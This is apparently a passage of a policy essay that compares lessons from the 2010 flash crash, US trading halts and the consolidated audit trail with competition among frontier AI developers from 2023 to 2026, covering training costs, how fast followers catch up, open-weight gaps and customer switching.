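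At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them, often to each other, and the extra volume made the program sell faster. For example, if fast traders passed 900 contracts among themselves ten times, they would add 9,000 to the volume and the program would sell another 810, although no new buyer had arrived. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale by the same company, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

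| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 percent. Firms that buy it sell shares at the same time, which spreads the fall to stock exchanges |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls another 1.7 percent. Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are below 1 percent of their morning level, and CME pauses trading |
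| 2:45:33 | CME resumes trading, and the E-Mini soon starts to recover |
| From about 2:45 | Dealers withdraw from many individual shares, some of which go on falling |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The main indexes had already lost more than 4 percent since the previous day's close when they dropped another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. They closed about 3 percent down on the day. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, about 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., and more than 98 percent of them traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

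Some trades during the crash took place at absurd prices. Dealers required to quote prices at all times often did so with "stub quotes", placeholders at prices where they never expected to trade. Once the real orders had gone, orders to buy or sell at any price were filled at the placeholder prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's briefly traded at $99,999.99.

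More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel them. Sales at half the 2:40 price were not cancelled, because they were only 50 percent away from it.

### A pause on one exchange and a slowdown on another

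CME's pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Suppose buyers are waiting for 50 contracts at $100, 50 at $99 and 50 at $98. Someone sells 50 at $100, which sets off a stop order for 50 more. That order sells at $99 and sets off another, which sells at $98 and leaves no buy orders. CME's system checks whether waiting stop orders would carry the price beyond a set range and, if so, pauses matching for a few seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, so new buyers can arrive before the chain continues.

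According to CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), several traders together sold 1,100 contracts, worth about $58 million, just before the pause, and the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in half a second. The spread, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points for less than a thousandth of a second. CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with the rally that followed. CME had an interest in crediting its own pause, but the September report also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those seconds.

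The NYSE had a similar device for individual shares, called liquidity replenishment points. When a share's price moved too far too quickly, the NYSE paused automatic trading in it so that more orders could arrive. But Nasdaq, BATS and many other venues kept trading the same share at full speed. The order-protection rule covers only prices that a broker can trade at immediately and automatically, so during an NYSE pause brokers could ignore its prices and sell elsewhere for less. Many sell orders therefore went to venues with fewer buyers. A pause by a single AI developer would have the same weakness if its customers could switch to a rival.

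CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published that May, treated this mismatch between exchanges' rules as one of its working hypotheses. Euromoney's *FX comment* treated the point as more or less obvious, and quoted Schapiro's view that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse. The NYSE's critics blamed it for withdrawing when buyers were scarce, while the NYSE could reply that the other venues should have slowed down too. A common rule on slowing trading would have solved the problem in either case.

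Exchanges also bypassed one another deliberately. An exchange may declare "self-help" against another that appears to be responding too slowly. It can then disregard the other's prices and stop sending orders there. Nasdaq and BATS declared self-help against NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE. Arca was the main exchange for most exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The preliminary findings raised the possibility that losing access to Arca's buyers had hurt these funds more than other securities.

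Traders also had reason to distrust the prices they saw. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the NYSE's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). The NYSE's private data feeds were much faster, so the shared feed lagged further behind them than usual.

The September report attributed the fall in individual shares mainly to the trading firms' own pauses, rather than to any of these causes. Many firms' systems were set to stop when prices moved too sharply, and the firms then had to decide whether to return. Some widened their spreads, and a significant number left the market altogether. One firm's pause does little harm, but many firms left at once and for different lengths of time. Wholesalers also sent most small investors' orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left,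 instead of filling the orders themselves.

The contrast between CME and the NYSE is suggestive, but the two markets differed in other ways. The E-Mini is one very heavily traded contract, while the NYSE was slowing trading in many shares at once, some of which had few buyers on an ordinary day. A large fund tracking the S&P 500 also recovered shortly after the E-Mini, although it traded on many exchanges and had no pause of its own. CME's pause did not prevent the worst share trades, which came after the E-Mini had begun to rise.

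Keeping all the trading on one exchange also means that a breakdown there can stop all of it. On 28 November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped CME's futures and options trading for hours, as Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* (2025) reported. When the NYSE went down for more than three hours in July 2015, NYSE-listed shares kept trading elsewhere.

### Halts that bind every venue

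The SEC first responded on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, by requiring every US market to stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In September it extended the rule to some funds and to the Russell 1000, a list of large companies. In November it banned stub quotes, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for securities firms.

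Under these halts, one mistaken trade at an absurd price could stop trading in a healthy share. From 2013 the exchanges replaced them with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks such trades. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either side for large companies and 10 percent for most others. A large company's share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42, on exchanges and off them. The band would have prevented Accenture from trading at a cent. If some of the shares offered at $38 are still for sale after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which every venue must observe.

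Regulators also rewrote the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares together and were introduced after the 1987 crash. In 2010 they halted trading only if the Dow fell at least 10 percent. On 6 May it fell just over 9 percent at its lowest point, and a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading anyway. Since 2013 the breakers have been based on the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 percent from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Options and index futures stop too, so sellers can't move to Chicago while trading in New York is halted.

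### August 2015 and March 2020

The new bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China set off heavy selling at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Funds were affected most, and one of the largest tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell 26 percent, although the index never fell much more than 5 percent.

The halts probably contributed to this. Dealers value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares in it, and protect themselves by trading those shares or a similar fund. That morning many shares had not opened and others were paused, so dealers could do neither safely. They bid low or not at all, which caused more pauses. The bands then slowed the recovery. If a fund reopened at an unrealistically low price, the new band formed around that price, and the fund hit the upper limit as soon as buyers returned. Some funds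 paused many times in one morning.

In response, the exchanges started using the previous day's close as the reference price for a share that had not yet traded at the opening. They also stopped other venues from resuming trading in a share until the main exchange had reopened it with an auction, which gathers buyers and sellers at a single price. The problem on 6 May was that venues could keep trading without the NYSE, but after 2015 they had to wait for the main exchange even when it was slow to reopen.

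The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, after more than 22 years without a halt.

| Date | When trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Minutes after the opening | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | Minutes after the opening | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | Within seconds of the opening | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | Early afternoon | down 5.2% |

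On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had stopped. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because a pause can bring buyers back when prices have fallen without good reason, as in 2010, but can't undo bad news. The more serious worry is that a threshold pulls prices toward it, as traders who fear being locked in rush to sell before the halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant sign of this and judged that the halts had worked as intended. But its members had helped design and run the system, and four halts within eight trading days are a small sample. The SEC made the circuit breakers permanent in 2022.

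### Supervising trades that cross exchanges

US law leaves much of the daily policing of markets to self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under the SEC's supervision. These include every stock exchange and FINRA. An exchange has a reason to be lenient when it polices its own customers, because it earns money from their trading.

Splitting trading between exchanges also makes manipulation harder to detect. Suppose a trader who owns shares places large buy orders on exchange A, planning to cancel them, and sells her shares on exchange B at the higher price that results. A has a record only of the cancelled orders, and B only of an ordinary sale. FINRA can connect the two because it supervises brokers wherever they trade and monitors trading on many exchanges under contract. This arrangement is partly voluntary, and the NYSE, which handed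 its market surveillance to FINRA in 2010, took much of it back from 2016.

Regulators spent almost five months reconstructing the flash crash. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. The trail does not cover futures, so it would have recorded the collapse in individual shares but not the E-Mini selling that preceded it.

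The 2010 report did not identify spoofing, the placing of orders that the trader intends to cancel, but SIFMA lists it among the main causes of the crash. US authorities first brought a spoofing charge over the crash in 2015, against Navinder Sarao, who had traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

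### Who pays for the audit trail

The audit trail was expected to cost $55.8 million a year, but its annual cost rose to more than $248 million, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026), a note by the law firm Katten. Exchanges and FINRA paid the whole cost at first, according to the system's official website, CAT NMS Plan. In September 2023 the SEC approved a model that divided the cost between them and the brokers and let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck the model down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass on their share.

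In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding model for the consolidated audit trail (CAT), according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. It splits the CAT charge for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange, or FINRA if the trade took place off exchange. The company that runs the trail proposed cuts worth $55 million to $73 million a year, according to National Law Review's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* (2026).

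Nobody who could reduce the cost of the consolidated audit trail had to pay all of it. The SEC decided what the trail must record, the exchanges and FINRA ran it, and brokers paid much of the cost. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* attributed the overruns to this funding model and recommended moving the cost to the SEC's own budget.

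On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to do that and to rescind Rule 613. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report essentially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would pay. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. Moving the cost from the industry to taxpayers saves nothing by itself, so much of that figure probably comes from cuts already under way.

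The proposal would leave brokers' duty to report largely unchanged. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. That is more than 3,000 times as long as a typical race between fast traders in the UK study of speed, so brokers' records alone would not show who moved first.

Privacy was another complaint. The American Securities Association, which represents brokers, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Earlier in 2026 the SEC had permanently stopped collecting details that identify individual investors.

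Nasdaq, Cboe, MEMX, FINRA and Citadel supported funding from Congress when the SEC asked for views in April, which is unsurprising, since they would no longer have to contribute. Their contributions did not need an annual vote, but under the proposal Congress could cut the trail's budget in any year. Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for all self-regulatory organisations to have equal access to the data. Exchanges would still have to police their own markets, but they would no longer control the records they need to do it. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

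## Frontier models and their fast followers, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the number of developers selling models close to the best ones rose, even though training became far more expensive. If AI development becomes concentrated among a few developers, economies of scale are a likelier cause than the network effects that draw traders to one exchange. But economies of scale should have made smaller developers fall further behind as training costs rose.

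### What a frontier developer spends

OpenAI has said that GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, and Goldstein and Salib repeat speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion in 2025. Both figures roughly fit a trend that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which spending on computing for the largest models grew about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and at that pace the largest training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra suggested that the trend might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, though their figures imply 2031. They expect growth to slow eventually because no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever.

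Estimates like these usually count only the computing for the final training run and leave out trial runs, researchers' salaries and data. Company accounts include all of these. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, when revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion. A $1 billion training run would be about 3 percent of those costs.

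Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed costs of AI are small relative to demand. They compare OpenAI's revenue of more than $13 billion with $1 billion for training and perhaps $5 billion for answering users' questions. On those numbers OpenAI should have made several billion dollars in 2025, but it lost nearly $21 billion on its operations. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in research and growth. They are probably right, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to spend on research again for the next model, so much of that investment is a fixed cost.

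Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave more detail in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to go public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating profit of $1.62 billion before share-based pay and some other non-cash items.

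Anthropic's figures allow a rough test for economies of scale. In the last quarter of 2025 the company took in about 67 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing capacity. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.07, with revenue of $11.6 billion and a computing bill of $5.6 billion. Economies of scale should produce this pattern, but so would higher prices or a better model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the bill for the half-year, but how much of it counts as a fixed cost depends on how Anthropic divided its computers between research and customers.

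Anthropic reached the frontier using surprisingly little of its investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), puts the total it had raised by October at $141 billion and its remaining cash at $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion in the five years since its founding. Most start-ups could not afford that, but a large technology company or a government could. In November Anthropic raised another $81 billion in an IPO that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

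The next five years will cost far more. Anthropic has signed seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion in total, and it must pay about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Contracts like these make a large part of a developer's running costs fixed, so it can't shrink when customers leave, as a developer that rents computers by the hour can.

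### How OpenAI's lead shrank

When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, so OpenAI had most of the market. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, the market had changed, and they described "fierce competition."

The LMSYS ranking scores models by having people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. A model that scores Δ points more than another has a predicted probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of winning a comparison. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1340 and Google's scored 1303, so OpenAI's model would be expected to win 55.3 percent of comparisons with Google's. It would be expected to win 57.7 percent against Anthropic's model, which ranked fourth, and about 71 percent against the original GPT-4, which scored 1186. The four leading developers were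 closer to one another than any of them was to the original GPT-4, which had dominated the market 20 months before.

Korinek and Vipra nonetheless kept their warning about concentration. Many companies entered search and social media and lost money for years, and then one or two survivors collected monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI, because the number of developers a market can support depends on its size and the cost of staying in it. Suppose customers pay $40 billion a year more than it costs to answer their questions, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. The market can then support four developers. Now suppose the cost of staying at the frontier triples. The market can support two developers if the $40 billion doubles and six if it grows fivefold.

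Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs had already driven out some companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

Since then the field has grown. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Over about three years, the number of developers at what the OECD calls the economic frontier rose from 2 to 8.

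That is more than the three or four companies Goldstein and Salib count, because the OECD's definition of the frontier includes price. Suppose one model scores 60 on a quality index and costs $10 for a given amount of text, a second scores 50 and costs $1, and a third scores 50 and costs $2. The OECD would put the first two on the frontier, because no cheaper model scores as high. So a developer can join the eight without ever having had the best model. A model typically stays on the frontier for only a few months.

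Customers have gained a great deal from this. The OECD's price index, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Bills may not have fallen as much, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more text per task. An agent that uses ten times as much text at a fifth of the price costs twice as much. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects risks to competition to grow, mainly because of concentration in chips, cloud computing and data.

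### The arithmetic of catching up

Goldstein and Salib think followers can keep up because a model's performance grows very slowly with training compute. Performance follows a power law, and doubling it takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If doubling takes a thousand times as much, performance is proportional to compute^0.1, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2.

| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Follower's performance as a share of the leader's |
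|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 63% |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 79 percent of the leader's performance, but customers might not pay 79 percent of the leader's price for it. The research behind this estimate measured performance by how well a model predicts text, and a small drop in that measure can decide whether a program the model writes runs or fails.

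Training costs also fall over time, halving every eight months by an estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $595 million after six months, $354 million after a year and $125 million after two years. Waiting six months saves a useful 40 percent, but the follower's model still isn't cheap, contrary to what Goldstein and Salib say. Their evidence is mostly one Chinese company, DeepSeek.

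### DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported that it had cost just over $5 million to train. Goldstein and Salib name the two models as their main example of fast following. But the $100 million they compare with DeepSeek's $5 million is the cost of training GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI hasn't published a training cost for GPT-4o.

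V3 therefore cost about a twentieth as much as GPT-4. (Goldstein and Salib also give the figure as a tenth, which doesn't fit their own numbers.) If costs halve every eight months, matching GPT-4 after 21 months should have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek spent a third of that on a much better model.

The comparison with GPT-4o requires a guess about what GPT-4o cost. If it also cost $100 million, matching it seven months later should have cost about $55 million, and DeepSeek spent about a tenth of that. But GPT-4o may have been much cheaper than GPT-4. By November 2024 OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent, which suggests its newer models were smaller. If GPT-4o cost $20 million, the expected cost of matching it was $11 million, and DeepSeek's result looks good but not astonishing.

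The $5 million also excludes the research through which DeepSeek learned to train such a model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure excludes its research too, and that anyone can now copy V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek published its methods. That reply works for V3, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the frontier has to match a new model every few months, and it can do that cheaply only if somebody keeps doing the research.

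Later models can be compared more broadly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Epoch AI also estimates the compute used to train some of these models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
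| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. General improvements in training efficiency would explain a saving of about 40 percent, which leaves a factor of about seven. Some of that gap may be error, since Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The rest could come from better engineering, from copying, or from knowing which approach had worked for the leader. Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher, so compute alone can't explain scores at the frontier either.

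Goldstein and Salib don't see the leaders' advantage of a few months as a problem. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from the results. A six-month lead might provide about the right reward, so Goldstein and Salib advise governments to do nothing for now. They especially oppose regulating AI developers like utilities, because regulators would have to choose between research projects, and nobody can predict which will pay off. Anthropic's results are consistent with the idea that a short lead can be profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, although open-weight models were only months behind.

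### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measurements of this gap count the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model with at least the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. A single comparison is very rough. Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, and the top of that range is higher than its estimate for GPT-5.5, a leading closed model released three days later. Averages over many models are more reliable.

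Epoch AI found an average gap of three months on its index in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps in newer results for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covers a study in which the UK government's AI institute examined cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws.

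| Test | Published | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The table mixes different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap is widening. The increase from three to four months on the general index is small enough to be noise.

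The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, or on ones like them, so the longer gap is probably closer to what a customer with an unfamiliar problem would experience.

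Measuring a follower's lag by how long ago a leader reached the same score can also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that, on another index, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, equal to a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4 months are how long open-weight models took to match a score of 51, and nobody could yet know how long they would take to match 60. The same delay also leaves a larger gap in scores when progress is fast. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If it rose steadily, a follower seven months behind would score about 44 percent when the leader scored 80.

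These comparisons all use released models, but leading companies use their strongest models internally first and offer some of them only to selected customers. If a company works with a new model for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the public version is seven months behind the company's own researchers. The website Tech Jack Solutions suggests that the true gap could be six or eight months or more, which is a reasonable guess. The gap in released models is the one that matters to a business choosing between products, but the gap in unreleased models matters more for who makes the next breakthrough.

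Followers are now good enough to take paying work from the leaders. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that by August 2026 the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

### AI that speeds up AI research

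Korinek and Vipra describe how followers could stop catching up. A developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, which gives it still better models. Unless progress becomes harder too quickly, the leader could pull away until nobody else can compete. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper, AI was producing more than a quarter of Google's new code. It now writes most of the code at the leading developers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company has told investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

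A hypothetical case illustrates how this could work. A leader has made 12 months of progress, measured at today's research speed, and a follower has made 8. Any developer that reaches 12 months has a model that triples its research speed.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The gap in progress triples, but the follower still reaches each level exactly four months after the leader. The leader reaches 24 in month 4, and the follower in month 8. Feedback from AI to AI research therefore makes each month of delay more valuable, but doesn't by itself lengthen the delay. For the delay to grow, the leader must have something that the follower won't have four months later, such as far more compute or a model that it keeps to itself.

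The delay could also shrink, because rivals can use a leader's best model in their own research once it is on sale, and open-weight models that can do serious coding work help everyone who downloads them. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading developers to share research results or give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. This would be a kind of fair-access rule, but it would carry safety risks that an exchange's data feed does not.

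There is little evidence so far of a runaway leader. The three-month gap that Epoch AI found in October 2025 corresponded to about 7 points on its index, and the four-month gap in May 2026 to about 8. If AI research had sped up sharply, each month of delay should have meant a larger gap in points, but it apparently meant a slightly smaller one. These figures are rounded, and the latest are from May 2026, before Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models of the autumn.

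### Copying a model from its answers

A follower can also learn directly from a leader's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The follower only has to imitate good answers, which the leader had to discover how to produce. This method, called distillation, can be very cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 for a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so ten billion tokens of GPT-4o's answers would have cost about $100,000.

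Leaders can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning, or not selling the model at all. If followers depend heavily on distillation, these measures could lengthen the gap considerably. The unexplained factor of seven in Moonshot's compute is consistent with heavy distillation, but also with good engineering.

Secrecy has so far done little to keep followers from catching up with the leaders. Most AI companies published their methods freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then largely stopped. Followers still caught up with GPT-4 within two years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step, and showed users only a summary of those steps. DeepSeek's R1 came close to matching o1 four months later, around when the gap between open and closed models was smallest.

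Refusing to sell a model is a stronger measure because it keeps others from training on the model's answers, but the leader gives up the revenue that pays for its research.

### Costs against revenue

Korinek and Vipra also worry that costs will outgrow the market, which is easier to check. If training costs keep growing 3.1-fold a year, revenue has to grow by about 33 percent a quarter to keep pace. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 150 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45 percent in the third. That is still above the required rate, but a similar slowdown in the fourth quarter would bring growth below it. One company's sales are an imperfect guide to the whole market, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter and that Anthropic's growth is picking up again.

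The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to the OECD, and forecasts put the 2026 figure at $660 billion. Investors have so far been willing to fund this spending, although Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had reported as likely. One fund manager told Krudy that even this price was too high because so little is known about how well AI companies can protect their positions.

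Rising costs are also a problem for the followers. A developer that gives away its model's weights must earn money elsewhere, because anyone with enough computers can sell access to the same model. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that in July 2026 the typical leading open-weight model was only about 15 percent cheaper to use than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper. As costs rise, open-weight developers have more reason to withhold the weights of their best models. Alibaba already does this with some Qwen models. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, released in spring 2026, as available only through an online service, while anyone can download many earlier Qwen models.

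## How easily users switch between AI models

Cheaper rivals can take business from the leading developers only if customers can switch to them. A share trader who moves to a small exchange loses liquidity unless other traders move too. Programmers can usually try a different AI model without losing much, but a company that has built its daily work around one developer's agents may find it hard to switch.

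### Three kinds of network effect

People who say AI has network effects may mean that users benefit directly from each other, as traders do. They may also mean that users' data improve the model, or that a large user base attracts outside companies to build tools for the model.

An AI user gains almost nothing directly from other people using the same model because, unlike a trader, they get the same answer however many others there are. Crowding may even delay the answer, though *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found only weak evidence that heavy traffic slows a model's host. Colleagues who share files and conversations with one assistant do benefit from each other's use, but that benefit doesn't extend beyond their company.

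It is harder to tell how much user data matter. Goldstein and Salib argued that models now improve mostly by practising in environments that engineers build. Developers don't publish how much each kind of training contributes, so the evidence is indirect. As late as May 2026, ChatGPT had more than four times as many monthly users as Claude. Yet the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose from about 4 percent in January 2025 to 44.8 percent in October 2026, when 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. If user data were decisive, OpenAI's lead should have grown. User data could still have a narrower effect, since Anthropic has been strongest in coding and working programmers may have supplied it with unusually useful data.

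Narayanan and Kapur write in *Up the Stack* that the data effect is much discussed but not yet realised, because companies have been reluctant to let developers train on their material. This material includes chat logs, the systems in which a customer's agents work, the records of what those agents did, and the customer's private tests. A real insurer's claims system is probably a better place for a model to practise than an engineer's imitation of one. The move to environments built for training may therefore have made conversations less valuable and customers' systems more valuable. Narayanan and Kapur think that one willing customer in each industry could be enough to start the effect.

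Third-party tools made Windows hard to leave, and AI developers have tried to repeat this. Narayanan and Kapur consider OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, a failure. They consider the range of plugins for Claude too limited to keep users from leaving.

### What the traffic on OpenRouter and Azure shows

Demirer and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on switching. They collected prices (July 2023 to December 2025) and daily usage (January to December 2025) from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. They also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

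The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on the platform at some point during the year.

Fewer customers were changing developers than this suggests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. In August, xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that one popular coding app offered for free. It gained a large share within a week, while use of the other leading models kept growing as before. Demirer and colleagues looked only at the 20 days before and after each launch, so they would have missed slower switching.

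Demirer and colleagues used Azure records to measure multi-homing, which they counted as a firm using more than one model in a month. The share of firms that did so rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models in June 2025 did more than 90 percent of their work on one of them, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in those years, so a firm that used two sizes of GPT-4o counted as multi-homing, while a firm that used OpenAI through Azure and bought Claude elsewhere did not. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how many firms used rival developers. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that apps there commonly used several models at once.

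Demirer and colleagues estimated how users respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They related the logarithm of each host's daily tokens to the logarithm of its price, controlling for the host's speed, lasting differences between hosts, and each model's popularity on each day. The coefficient was −1.11, so a host that cut its price by 10 percent could expect about 12 percent more traffic.

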